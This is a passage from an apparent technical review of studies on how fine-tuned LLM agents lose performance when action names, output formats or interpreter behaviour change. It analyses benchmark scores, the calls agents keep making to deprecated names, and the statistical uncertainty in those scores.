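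Gu and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about the effect of trajectory fine-tuning. In their February 2026 preprint, they wrote that it "substantially amplifies" reliance on the interface. The wording in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, fits the scores better. There they write that fine-tuning "can amplify" this reliance, and they limit the sharp falls to "several environments".

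### How much of the training gain survives

A rename gap measures what an agent loses, but someone deciding whether training was worthwhile will also want to know what remains. The scores from Gu and colleagues allow this calculation, because they tested the same models before training. Let $S$ be a score with the original names and $S'$ the average of the scores with synonyms and symbols. The gain from training is then

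$$G = S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{untrained}}$$

with the original names, and

$$G' = S'_{\text{trained}} - S'_{\text{untrained}}$$

after renaming. The change in the gain, $G' - G$, equals the difference between the trained and untrained models' rename gaps, so it allows for any difficulty in the new names themselves.

In ScienceWorld, training raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 48.3 to 82.2, so $G$ is 33.9 points. After renaming, the trained model scored 53.0 with synonyms and 51.2 with symbols, an average of 52.1. The untrained model averaged 41.8 with the same new names. The surviving gain $G'$ is therefore 10.3 points, or 30 per cent of the original gain.

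The next table shows the same calculation for all four models. Each cell gives the gain in points, first with the original names and then after renaming.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.0 → 1.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 | 57.4 → 49.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.5 → −3.8 | 46.0 → 21.1 | 70.5 → 64.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.0 → −12.5 | 26.1 → 10.3 | 75.7 → 68.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.5 → −7.0 | 26.6 → 9.2 | 79.3 → 73.3 |

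In WebShop, agents keep between 85 and 93 per cent of their gain from training when actions are renamed. They learned things about shopping, such as which pages to open and which options to select, that they can apply under other names. In ScienceWorld, agents keep between 30 and 46 per cent of the gain. The trained models still do better than the untrained ones there, but most of the improvement measured by an ordinary benchmark depends on the original names.

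In ALFWorld, renaming the actions shrinks Gemma 3 4B's gain from training from 23 points to 1.5 and leaves the other three models below their untrained versions. Qwen3 8B completes 37 per cent of the tasks with renamed actions after training, compared with 49.5 per cent before. Gemma 3 12B's trained version is still 6.5 points ahead of the untrained one when the new names are synonyms, but 14 points behind when they are symbols.

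The calculation measures only how much of the improvement an agent can use when the names differ. An agent that loses its gain may still have learned something about the task. It may know that it has to heat the egg in the microwave but fail because it writes the wrong verb.

The method also requires that training raise the score, and in two of the other environments training lowered it. These are Maze, a text game about finding a route, and Wordle, the word-guessing game. With the original action names still in place, Qwen3 14B fell from 100 to 32 in both games after training. Qwen3 8B fell from 80 to 16 in Maze and from 88 to 20 in Wordle. Whatever the cause, a small rename gap in these games is little evidence of robustness, because the agents had already lost most of their ability before the actions were renamed.

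### Small test sets and low starting scores

Four of the ten AgentGym environments in the study by Gu and colleagues have very few test tasks. The film and weather environments have 20 tasks each, so one task is worth 5 points. Maze and Wordle have 25 each, so one task is worth 4. The standard error of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of one half, this is about 11 points for 20 tasks and 3.5 points for 200 tasks.

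Scores can swing widely in the film environment, where the agent has to look up facts in a film database. Only `get_search_movie` is renamed, to either `find_movie` or the meaningless symbol `z1`. Before training, Gemma 3 4B scored 40 with the original name and 75 with `z1`. After training, it scored 60 with the original name and 25 with `z1`. Each of these 35-point differences amounts to only seven tasks, and with dozens of comparisons on such small sets, some large differences will occur by chance.

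The AgentBench version of ALFWorld has the same problem. Gu and colleagues list 50 test tasks for it, but some agents score 45 per cent, which would be 22.5 tasks. Every score is a multiple of 5, so the test probably used 20 tasks.

The main findings do not depend on these environments. ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop each have 200 tasks in AgentGym, and WebShop also has 200 in AgentBench. With 200 tasks, a loss of more than 20 points is well beyond chance, but some of the surviving gains in ALFWorld are uncertain. The Qwen3 models' gains of 5 and 4.5 points from training, measured with the original names, could be noise. After renaming, the 3.8-point deficit for Gemma 3 12B could also be noise, and perhaps the 7-point deficit for Qwen3 14B, but the 12.5-point deficit for Qwen3 8B is harder to explain that way. These estimates cover only the variation from the choice of test tasks, and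 training the same model again might add more.

Low starting scores may also explain why Agent-FLAN looks robust. Gu and colleagues describe it as often less affected than AgentLM. They link this to its training, which aims to separate reasoning from output format, but note that they have not tested the link. But with the original names, Agent-FLAN scores below 10 in four of the six AgentBench environments. It scores 0 in ALFWorld and 2.5 in the knowledge-graph task, so it could not fall much in either.

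The evidence that Agent-FLAN is robust to renamed actions is weak. The database task is better evidence of robustness, since Agent-FLAN's score there only falls from 28.3 to an average of 27.8. But on WebShop, the only environment where it starts with a high score, it loses 39.3 points on average, or 85 per cent. Fu and colleagues also measured a 15.8-point loss for their Llama 3 version when `go to` was renamed `move to`.

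### Different results in the same shop

AgentLM and the trained Qwen3 models learned to shop by imitation, from data that used the names `search` and `click`. After renaming, the AgentLM models lost between 49 and 57 points, while the Qwen3 models lost 4 and 6. Gu and colleagues used `find` and `press` for Qwen3, and Tajdini and colleagues saw AgentLM-7B's score collapse with the same names, so the choice of synonyms does not explain the difference.

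One possible reason is the amount of training data, since AgentTraj-L contains about eleven times as many WebShop runs as AgentInstruct. Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions mean more reliably when they have few action names to learn and many examples. This fits the AgentGym results, where WebShop has far fewer action names than ScienceWorld and nearly twice as many runs.

This explanation fits the AgentBench results less well. The knowledge-graph task has seven action names and 324 training runs, while WebShop has two names and 351 runs, so the knowledge-graph task should be harder. Yet the AgentLM models lost fewer than 9 points on it and nearly all of their score on WebShop. The knowledge-graph runs are longer, at about 12 rounds compared with 7, but that difference seems small relative to the gap in results.

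The starting model probably matters too. All four AgentGym-trained agents learned from the same data, but Gemma 3 4B lost 23 points in WebShop while Qwen3 8B lost 3.8. Gemma already showed much of this loss before training. The small test with anonymous tool names in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* suggests a similar difference between the two model families. Llama 2 is two years older than either family and may have been worse at following an unfamiliar action list.

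Separating these explanations would require training Llama 2 on the larger dataset or Qwen3 on the smaller one, and then renaming the shop's actions. Gu and colleagues did train Qwen3 8B on AgentInstruct, but they report its post-renaming scores only for the database and operating-system tasks. The AgentLM collapse is good evidence about how AgentLM behaves, but until someone runs the missing test, it is weaker evidence about imitation in general.

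### Age and size of the models

The largest drops in score come from the oldest models. AgentLM and the original Agent-FLAN are built on Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. The agents that Fu and colleagues tested use Llama 3, from April 2024. The newest models trained on trajectories in these tests are Gemma 3 and Qwen3, both from spring 2025, and the largest of them has 14 billion parameters. AgentLM-70B is much larger but is one of the oldest, so the tests include no trajectory-trained agent that is both large and recent.

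Tajdini and colleagues used newer models, including Qwen3.5 from February 2026, but their only agent trained on trajectories was AgentLM-7B. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters, which they list as a limitation.

Some evidence on larger models comes from outside agent research. *ALIAS* (2026) examines how models write formal specifications in TLA+, a language for describing exactly how a software system should behave. When the identifiers in the tasks were renamed, the share of specifications that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got right fell by about a third. The share for OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 9.2 to 7.0 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

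*ALIAS* gives reasons to doubt that the fall for Claude Opus 4.8 is a sign of memorisation. In 78 of the tasks, the description leaves out a name that the specification must contain. Once that name is a random string, no model can supply it, however well it understands the system. Renaming also lowered a Qwen model's correctness by 4.9 points on tasks it had never seen and so could not have memorised.

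## Changed output formats

An agent can pick the right action, use a name the environment accepts, and still fail because it writes the call in the wrong form. The Beijing map agents that Lv and colleagues tested find the place a phone number belongs to by writing `{"tool": "caller_id_lookup", "args": {"tel": "00001433"}}` between a pair of tags. Only `caller_id_lookup` names an action. The tags, the punctuation, the key `args`, which holds the arguments, and the layout of the result, here `{"name": "sqtdfxvz"}`, all belong to the format.

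*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) counts errors of name and format separately. An output has an invalid format if it breaks the format instructions, and is an invalid action if it follows them but selects an action the environment does not allow. The paper attributes both mostly to poor instruction following. An agent trained on hundreds of runs in one format may also make these errors out of habit.

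Gu and colleagues treat names and formats together as the interface. In four of their 16 environments, the new words replace only labels or markup, so these results are easy to mistake for evidence about renamed actions. The table lists these changes and two by Lv and colleagues.

| Part of the format | Original | Replacements | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels before a thought and a command | `THOUGHT`, `ACTION` | `THINK`, `MOVE` or `z1`, `z2` | ALFWorld in AgentBench |
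| Labels for the kind of reply | `Operation`, `Answer` | `Execute`, `Reply` or `z1`, `z2` | Database task in AgentBench |
| Language tag on a code block | `sql` | `query` or `z` | SQLGym |
| Label before a guess | `Action:` | `Guess:` or `Z` | Wordle |
| Key that holds the arguments | `args` | `arguments` | Beijing map questions |
| Layout of results | `{"location": "116.350646,40.222574"}` | `{location is 116.350646,40.222574}` | Beijing map questions |

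On Mind2Web, the `Answer` label changes along with three operations such as `CLICK`, which combines a format change with renamed actions. GPT-4o-mini scored 0 with the original wording and 16.5 with the synonyms, so a new format can also help.

### New labels in ALFWorld and the database task

In the AgentBench version of ALFWorld, the agent writes its reasoning after `THOUGHT` and a household command after `ACTION`. Gu and colleagues changed these two labels and left the commands unchanged. In the database task, they changed the labels that distinguish a query from a final answer. Each cell lists the scores with the original labels, synonyms, and symbols, in that order.

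| Agent | ALFWorld | Database |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 5 → 0 / 0 | 24.0 → 31.7 / 27.0 |
| AgentLM-13B | 40 → 30 / 0 | 38.0 → 38.3 / 38.3 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50 → 45 / 35 | 42.0 → 2.0 / 13.3 |
| Agent-FLAN | 0 → 5 / 0 | 28.3 → 29.3 / 26.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45 → 55 / 40 | 57.3 → 53.3 / 55.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 → 25 / 40 | 49.3 → 47.7 / 49.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60 → 50 / 45 | 59.0 → 58.0 / 58.7 |

The ALFWorld scores are consistent with a test of 20 tasks, the size of the development set that Liu and colleagues released with the benchmark. If there were 20 tasks, AgentLM-13B's successes fell from eight to six with synonyms and to zero with symbols. The drop to six could be chance, but the drop to zero is hard to explain that way.

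The other ALFWorld results are weak evidence of reliance on the labels. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each lost 12.5 points on average, more than the 10 points that AgentLM-70B lost. `MOVE` may also be a poor substitute for `ACTION` in a game where many commands move the agent. AgentLM-7B solved only one task even before the labels changed. Zeng and colleagues reported an ALFWorld score of 84 for the same model, so some other difference in the set-up apparently affected its score far more than changing the labels could.

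The database task has 300 questions, so differences in scores are much less likely to be due to chance. AgentLM-70B answered 126 correctly with the original labels, 6 with `Execute` and `Reply`, and 40 with `z1` and `z2`. The two smaller AgentLM models were trained on the same trajectories but did no worse with the new labels, so training on one set of labels is not enough by itself to cause the drop.

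The loss may be so complete because a single unreadable reply can end a database run. This doesn't explain why only the largest model failed.

Gu and colleagues show one failed database run but don't name the model. The question is how many medals the United States won, and the agent may either `Execute` an SQL statement or `Reply` with a final answer. The agent writes that it should look up the Total column, then replies with `["Total"]`, the column's header, without running a query. The parser rejects the output, which also contains two questions the agent made up, about China's gold medals in 2008 and American bronze medals in 2012, with the answers `["Gold"]` and `["Bronze"]`.

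This agent adopted the new label, writing `Reply` where it would once have written `Answer`, but it no longer queried the database before answering. In the training runs, the word `Operation` introduced each query. The habit of querying may have depended on that cue, but one printed run is not enough to tell.

### A code tag that models already knew

In SQLGym, an AgentGym environment, the agent answers a question about a database by writing an SQL query in a code block that opens with three backticks and the language tag `sql`. Changing the tag hurt the trained agents least, even though they had seen the original in 3,000 recorded runs. Each cell again gives the results with the original tag, the synonym and the symbol.

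| Model | Before trajectory fine-tuning | After trajectory fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.0 → 1.0 / 0.5 | 5.0 → 7.0 / 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13.5 → 7.0 / 11.5 | 11.5 → 9.5 / 12.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 → 11.5 / 2.5 | 12.0 → 12.5 / 8.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.5 → 10.5 / 10.0 | 16.0 → 17.0 / 16.0 |

The untrained models lost 4.6 points on average, while the trained ones lost none. All these scores are low, but with 200 tasks the standard error is about 2 points, so the largest drops are unlikely to be noise.

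The untrained models probably learned the `sql` tag before this experiment, because documentation and chat answers usually mark SQL with it. When the environment required `query`, untrained Gemma 3 4B still opened blocks with `sql` about seven times per task. When the new tag was `z`, GPT-4o-mini wrote `sql` about once per task, but its score only fell from 14.0 to 13.5. It apparently corrected itself after the error message.

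An untrained agent is therefore not a neutral control when the original format is widely used. Trajectory fine-tuning also did not always stop agents from using the old format. When the environment required `z`, Qwen3 8B wrote the old tag 0.8 times per task before training and 9.6 times after.

The Wordle results add little because each format was tested on only 25 games. The trained Qwen3 8B won five with `Action:`, three with `Guess:` and one with `Z`.

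### Argument keys and the layout of results

Lv and colleagues found almost no harm from changing the argument key or the layout of results. They tested Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters before training, after imitation training, and after reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The table gives the percentage of 880 questions the model answered correctly.

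| Agent | Original format | New argument key | New result layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.3 |
| Imitation | 82.3 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 92.4 | 90.5 |

An earlier checkpoint of the imitation agent even gained 11 points with the new key and 9 with the new layout. The gains probably reflect a low starting score, since the checkpoint also improved when the researchers reworded the questions.

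Both changes were mild. The new prompt includes a complete call with `arguments`, so the agent only has to copy the pattern. Lv and colleagues describe `arguments` as the standard key, and their main text gives the change in the opposite direction, from `arguments` to variants such as `args`. They don't specify whether the sandbox rejected calls with the old key. If it accepted them, an agent could have ignored the change without penalty.

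The new result layout drops some quotation marks and replaces a colon with "is". Lv and colleagues also mention Markdown tables and text logs, which would be harder to read, but their printed example is much closer to the original. The agent only has to read this layout, so a fixed habit of writing in one format would do little harm.

Some format changes may hurt more than others because of where they fall in the output. When the agent reaches the argument key, it has already decided to call a tool and written the tool's name. The labels in ALFWorld and the database task come earlier, where the agent decides what kind of output to write next. But the results from Fu and colleagues don't fit this explanation well. Their change from `with` to `using` came late in a command and involved no new decision, yet it hurt Agent-FLAN more than any of their other rewordings.

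The results may depend more on how strictly the software treats the old form and whether the model already knows the new one. These studies differ in models, training data and parsers, so they can't settle the question. A better test would give one agent several format changes, one at a time, and reject the old form in every case.

### Agent-FLAN's diagnosis from 2024

The concern that agents learn a format at the expense of reasoning predates the renaming tests. Working with Llama 2, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Agent-FLAN* that agent training data mix the skill of reasoning about the task with that of following a rigid output format. This format typically has labels for thoughts and actions, with arguments in JSON, a common notation for structured data.

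During fine-tuning, the loss on the format quickly fell to about 0.04, while the loss on the content was still 0.54. If these are averages per token, the model typically gave the expert's next token a probability of about 96 per cent for format tokens and 58 per cent for content tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the format and so failed to learn the reasoning.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers. A label that appears in every run is easy to predict, so its loss can be low without the model learning to reason any less well. When Chen and colleagues divided the loss more finely, the format was the easiest to learn and reasoning the hardest, with choosing the right function name and filling in its arguments in between.

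They also rewrote the data as ordinary conversation, separated it by skill, and halved the examples of one skill at a time. The score on T-Eval, a test of tool use, rose from 64.9 to 65.9 with half the format examples and fell to 63.8 with half the reasoning examples. This suggests that a model needs few examples to learn a format, but the differences are small. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the score fell by about half a point in both cases.

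Chen and colleagues also describe format hallucination, in which an agent uses its training format when the user wants a plain answer. Their Agent-H test, with 1,845 samples, checks replies for phrases that should not appear, such as `Thought:` or "I will use". A higher score means fewer such errors. FireAct, an earlier agent fine-tuned from Llama 2, scored 40.4, while Llama 2 itself scored 78.7. But AgentLM-7B scored 80.6, so training on trajectories does not always cause this problem. The ordinary conversations in AgentLM's training mixture may have prevented it.

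Agent-FLAN and AgentLM-7B both kept their scores when the labels in the database task were changed. Of the two, only Agent-FLAN was trained with format separated from reasoning, so this result does not show that the separation helps.

### Training with one interpreter and running with another

Agents can also come to depend on parts of the set-up that never appear in the text of a call. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that act by writing short Python programs containing tool calls. A persistent interpreter keeps the program's variables for the next turn, while a resetting one deletes them.

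A program that reads a variable from an earlier step works with one interpreter and raises an error with the other, so this change is not task-preserving in the narrow sense used for renaming. Every task can still be solved with either interpreter, because an agent can print what it needs or rebuild it.

In the main task, the agent inspects 40 to 65 items with hidden attributes and tries to select the most valuable set within a weight limit. The score is the value of its selection divided by the best possible value. May and colleagues collected training runs for the same 1,000 tasks with each interpreter and fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3 8B on each collection. They then ran both agents with both interpreters on 25 new tasks, allowing either 80 or 25 tool calls per turn.

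| Trained with | Run with | Score, 80 calls per turn | Score, 25 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Resetting | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Resetting | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Resetting | Resetting | 0.51 | 0.26 |

With 80 calls per turn, the agent trained with persistent variables could usually inspect all the items again after a reset. It kept most of its score but used 4.4 times as many tokens as with the persistent interpreter. With 25 calls per turn, the agent hit the limit before it finished inspecting, the reset erased its partial list, and it started again from the beginning. It averaged 681 inspections per task but reached only about 26 different items. It ran out of turns in 23 of the 25 tasks.

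May and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the gap between the two interpreters also widened at the lower limit. In two smaller tasks, the agents rarely or never reached the limit, and the researchers found no comparable collapse when they lowered it.

The agent trained with resets did worse when its variables persisted, even though this didn't restrict what it could do. This suggests that it had learned to depend on the familiar set-up, but each version of the interpreter also came with its own instructions, status message and examples. The training runs with resets were also about 2.3 times as long as those without, and 117 of the 1,000 showed signs of truncation.

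May and colleagues then kept variables for one turn whenever the call limit interrupted a program. This eliminated the missing-variable errors after interruptions but recovered only 17 per cent of the lost score. When they also told the agent which variables had been kept, it restarted after 31 per cent of interruptions instead of 86 per cent, but its score did not improve. The prompt still described an interpreter that resets, which may have discouraged the agent from relying on the variables. The agent may also never have learned how to resume an interrupted inspection.

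## Repeated calls to names that no longer exist

A *deprecated-name call* uses an action's original name after the environment has stopped accepting it. Gu and colleagues call this a legacy call. For example, an agent might write `click[xx-large]` in a shop that now accepts only `find` and `press`. The call fails even if the agent picked the right action, button and notation.

Other mistakes can cost an agent just as much but have different causes. Suppose the customer wants a shirt in size XX-large:

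| The agent writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| `press[small]` | Wrong choice: the shop accepts the call, but the shirt won't fit |
| `press xx-large` | Malformed call: the name is right, but the brackets are missing |
| `tap[xx-large]` | Invented name: the shop has never had this action |
| `click[xx-large]` | Deprecated name: the call would have worked before the renaming |

AgentBench counts invented and deprecated names together as invalid actions, so its error rates don't measure how often an agent returns to the names it was trained on. The PIPE wrapper removes the old names from the prompt and from the shop's replies, so an agent whose first call uses the old name `click[...]` most likely learned it in training.

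### Two recorded runs

Gu and colleagues print two runs in which an agent calls deprecated names, but they don't name the models. In WebShop, the agent has to find a men's dress shirt that meets several requirements, and the prompt lists `find[keywords]` and `press[value]`. The agent notes that it should select the matching filters and writes `click[delft]`, where "delft" is presumably a colour. The shop rejects the call with an error message that gives `press` as the replacement. The agent then writes `click[xx-large]` and gets the same error.

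In ALFWorld, the agent has to inspect a CD under a desk lamp. It reasons that the CD is probably on the desk and writes `go to desk 1`. The error message gives `navigate to` as the replacement, but the agent next writes `go to drawer 1`, which fails in the same way.

Neither agent repeats its failed call exactly. The shopping agent moves on from colour to size as if the first selection had gone through, and the household agent moves on from the desk to a drawer as if it had searched the desk and found nothing. Perhaps the error message had almost no effect on the next call. Or the agent may have treated the error as a problem with the argument, for example that "delft" was unavailable. The printed runs contain no reasoning between the two calls, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

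### Counts per task

Gu and colleagues also counted calls to deprecated names in the ten AgentGym environments. The table shows the average number of these calls per task in three of the environments, first with synonyms as the new names and then with symbols.

| Environment | Model | Before trajectory fine-tuning | After trajectory fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Gemma 3 4B | 0.15 / 0.01 | 13.22 / 14.27 |
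| ScienceWorld | Gemma 3 12B | 0.05 / 0.01 | 8.27 / 11.37 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3 8B | 0.01 / 0.00 | 3.69 / 6.70 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3 14B | 0.03 / 0.00 | 3.90 / 5.31 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 / 0.01 | 5.51 / 2.08 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.76 / 1.23 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3 8B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.39 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3 14B | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.28 |
| WebShop | Gemma 3 4B | 0.43 / 0.00 | 4.02 / 0.09 |
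| WebShop | Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.45 / 0.01 |
| WebShop | Qwen3 8B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| WebShop | Qwen3 14B | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.39 / 0.01 |

In ScienceWorld, models call the old names far more often after training. This increase is hard to attribute to anything but the training trajectories, because the same models almost never used the old names before training, with the same new names in place. In Maze, Wordle and the film environment, no model called an old name before or after training.

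Gu and colleagues link these calls to large sets of actions. The results for ScienceWorld, with 26 names, and Maze, with four, fit this explanation. But the number of names can't be the whole explanation, because the weather environment has 19 and no trained model averaged more than 0.05 deprecated-name calls per task there. Weather tools have long names such as `get_current_snow`, and a model may be more used to copying names like these from a list than copying ordinary verbs like `open`.

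An average can also make agents seem to repeat mistakes more than they do. The trained Qwen3 14B made 0.39 deprecated-name calls per WebShop task with synonyms. An agent that called an old name once in 39 per cent of tasks and then followed the correction would have the same average. In ScienceWorld, an agent might call each of several old names once and never repeat one. That could account for much of the 3.69 calls by Qwen3 8B, but is less likely to explain the 13 or 14 by Gemma 3 4B. The paper doesn't break the counts down by name or by run, so for most of the trained agents it is unclear whether they repeated mistakes after being corrected.

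Calls to deprecated names explain some of the losses from renaming better than others. In WebShop, they help explain why the trained Gemma 3 4B did much better with symbols than with synonyms. It wasted four calls per task on deprecated names with synonyms and almost none with symbols. If AgentGym's limit of 10 rounds applied, those four calls took up 40 per cent of the allowed rounds.

In ALFWorld, the same agent made fewer than half as many calls to deprecated names when actions were renamed to symbols as when they were renamed to synonyms, but it scored lower with symbols. The trained Qwen3 14B lost 19 points with symbols, although it made only 0.28 calls to deprecated names per task. Most of those calls would have used up only one round each, so it probably failed in other ways too, such as confusing one symbol with another.

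In ALFWorld and WebShop, all four trained models returned to the old names more often when actions were renamed with synonyms than with symbols. A word like `press` may make a model more likely to produce `click` than `z2` does. In ScienceWorld, all four returned to the old names more often with symbols, perhaps because 26 meaningless symbols are hard to keep track of and the old names are an easy fallback.

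### The exception in the SQL task

Gu and colleagues write that untrained agents virtually never make these calls. This holds in nine of the ten AgentGym environments, where no untrained model averaged more than 0.43 per task. The exception is SQLGym, where `query` or `z` replaced the code tag `sql`. Here is how often each model still wrote `sql`:

| Model | Before trajectory fine-tuning | After trajectory fine-tuning |
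|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.91 / 1.64 | 0.41 / 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.01 / 0.81 | 2.31 / 9.56 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.17 / 0.00 | 1.21 / 0.62 |

With `query`, the untrained Gemma 3 4B wrote the rejected tag more often than either trained Qwen3 model wrote old names in ScienceWorld. Gemma had not seen the SQLGym trajectories and had probably learned the tag in pretraining. So an agent can keep writing a rejected name after repeated corrections even without fine-tuning on trajectories, if its existing tendency to write that name is strong enough.

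Fine-tuning then made both Qwen3 models write the old tag more often, as one would expect when the trajectories all use `sql`, but it made both Gemma models write it less often. Perhaps the trajectories made the Gemma models attend more closely to the format in the prompt, but no experiment tests this. The exception also weakens the link between deprecated names and large sets of actions. Gu and colleagues list SQLGym among the environments with large and diverse action spaces, although their mapping for it has only one entry.

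The SQL results also show that counting calls to the old tag is a poor way to measure recovery. With the `z` tag, three untrained models wrote `sql` about once per task: GPT-4o-mini (1.00), GPT-3.5 (0.96) and Qwen3 8B (0.81). GPT-4o-mini's score barely changed, while GPT-3.5's fell from 13.5 to 5.5 and Qwen3 8B lost most of its score. After training, Qwen3 8B wrote the old tag nearly ten times per task but kept most of its score. A few very long loops could produce this average without affecting most tasks.

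### Why the old name comes back

An agent could keep writing `click` for at least three reasons. It may not process the new action list at all. It may process the list but follow a stronger habit from training. Or the run itself may make the agent more likely to repeat the old name, because each failed call leaves `click` in the record and PIPE's error message then repeats it.

The WebShop results are evidence against the idea that trained agents simply ignore the list of action names. When the list used symbols, the trained Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.09 deprecated-name calls per task, so at least 91 per cent of its tasks contained none. In those tasks it never saw an error message that translated an old name, so it must have taken `z1` and `z2` from the prompt. Yet the same model wrote `click` or `search` four times per task when the list gave `press` and `find`. This pattern fits well with a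 habit of using the old names that overrides the list more often for some new names than for others. Strange symbols may also make the list harder to overlook.

A similar habit appears in an agent that got new tools while its old ones kept working. *ToolAnchor* (2026) gave three image tools to Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for text-based research, and tested it on 100 questions. The new tools made up about 8 per cent of its calls, compared with 26 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 per cent for a general-purpose Qwen3 model. Tongyi used one of the new tools, the image descriptor, about as often as Gemini did, so it had evidently detected the additions. Its overall share was lower mostly because it searched the web far more.

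Asking the agent about what it has observed is a more direct way to tell whether it failed to read the information or read it but acted from habit. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) did this for facts about objects in ALFWorld in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They collected 100 cases in which a trained agent's reasoning neglected something it had just observed, such as a knife on the table in front of it. They added a yes-or-no question to the record and compared the model's scores for the two answers, after correcting for any general bias towards "yes" or "no".

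The agents' answers were close to neutral before the action, strongly wrong after it, and still wrong after the agents saw the result. When Wang and colleagues added a plain statement of the true situation to the record, the answers became correct and the agents completed more of the tasks. This held for agents trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning. The researchers selected cases of neglect, so the results don't show how common neglect is.

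The same method would work in the renamed shop. A researcher could ask the agent whether `click` is a valid action, once after the prompt and again after the first error. If the agent answers "yes", it has not taken in the change. If it answers "no" and then writes `click[xx-large]`, it has taken in the change well enough to answer a question, but its habit still determines the call. Gu and colleagues did not run such a test.

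The record of the run can't explain an agent's first call to a deprecated name, because the old name is not in it yet. Measuring the record's effect would require comparing how often an agent uses an old name on its first call with how often it does so after one, two or three errors. A rising rate would suggest that the failed calls strengthen the habit, while a constant rate would suggest that the habit alone is responsible. The published totals combine all of these calls, so they don't allow this comparison. Gu and colleagues mention that when both names work, an agent tends to stay with whichever it used early in the task, which suggests that its earlier calls have some influence even without errors.

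### Repeating a call that has just failed

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect of the record in six small instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main test is a simulated office with 12 tools for handling files, contacts, messages and the like. Gumaan broke each correct call in a fixed way so that every model faced the same mistakes. For example, `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` became `find_contacts(name='Dana Bergmann')`, which calls a tool that doesn't exist.

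Let $C$ be the record before the failed call $a$, and $o$ the error message that follows it. The *corrective gain* is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to writing the whole call. If the error message works as intended, the model becomes less likely to write the same call again and $G$ is positive. It was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.4. Per token, this multiplies the odds by about 2.8 in favour of repeating the failed call.

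To find out why, Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral reply $o_0$, which acknowledges the call but gives no sign of success or failure. This splits the change into two parts:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_0) - \log \pi(a \mid C)}_{\text{effect of the call being in the record}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, o) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_0)}_{\text{effect of the error message}}$$

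The presence of the call accounted for 83 per cent of the change. The error message accounted for the rest, so it made repetition slightly more likely, not less. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the error message made the models less likely to repeat the failed program, but this effect was far too weak to offset their tendency to copy it.

When the choice was limited to four candidate calls, one of them correct, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models always picked the most likely next token, they produced an exact copy of the failed call in 19 per cent of cases, compared with none before the attempt. That 19 per cent comes mostly from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated the call in 27 to 43 per cent of cases. The other three models did so in 0 to 3 per cent.

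Calling a tool that doesn't exist is the closest match to using a deprecated name in the renamed shop. For these calls, the corrective gain was negative in all six models, between −9.8 and −18.6. In a follow-up on two of the models, a longer error message with a hint about the correct call had no clear effect. A second failure of the same call made another repetition considerably more likely. Quoting the failed call in the error message also increased repetition in the smallest model, but not clearly in the other. PIPE's error message contains both a hint and the old name, so it may do little to correct models like these.

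Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, carry out 24 tasks on its own. Of its failed calls, 31 per cent exactly repeated an earlier failed call. When Gumaan deleted each failed attempt from the record, this rose to 80 per cent. The model always chose the most likely token, so it made the same call whenever it was given the same record. A model can therefore repeat a call without copying it from the record. A fine-tuned agent that favours `click` from the start could presumably keep producing it even with no old call in the record.

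The results don't carry over directly to the agents that Gu and colleagues tested. The smallest of those has 4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Gumaan's largest model, and within each model family the effect was weaker in the larger model. Extending the trend suggests that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Gumaan also measured repetition of whole calls, while the agents in the two recorded runs kept the name and changed the argument. Correct calls, which share most of their words with the failed ones, also became more likely, so copying could still favour the name alone.

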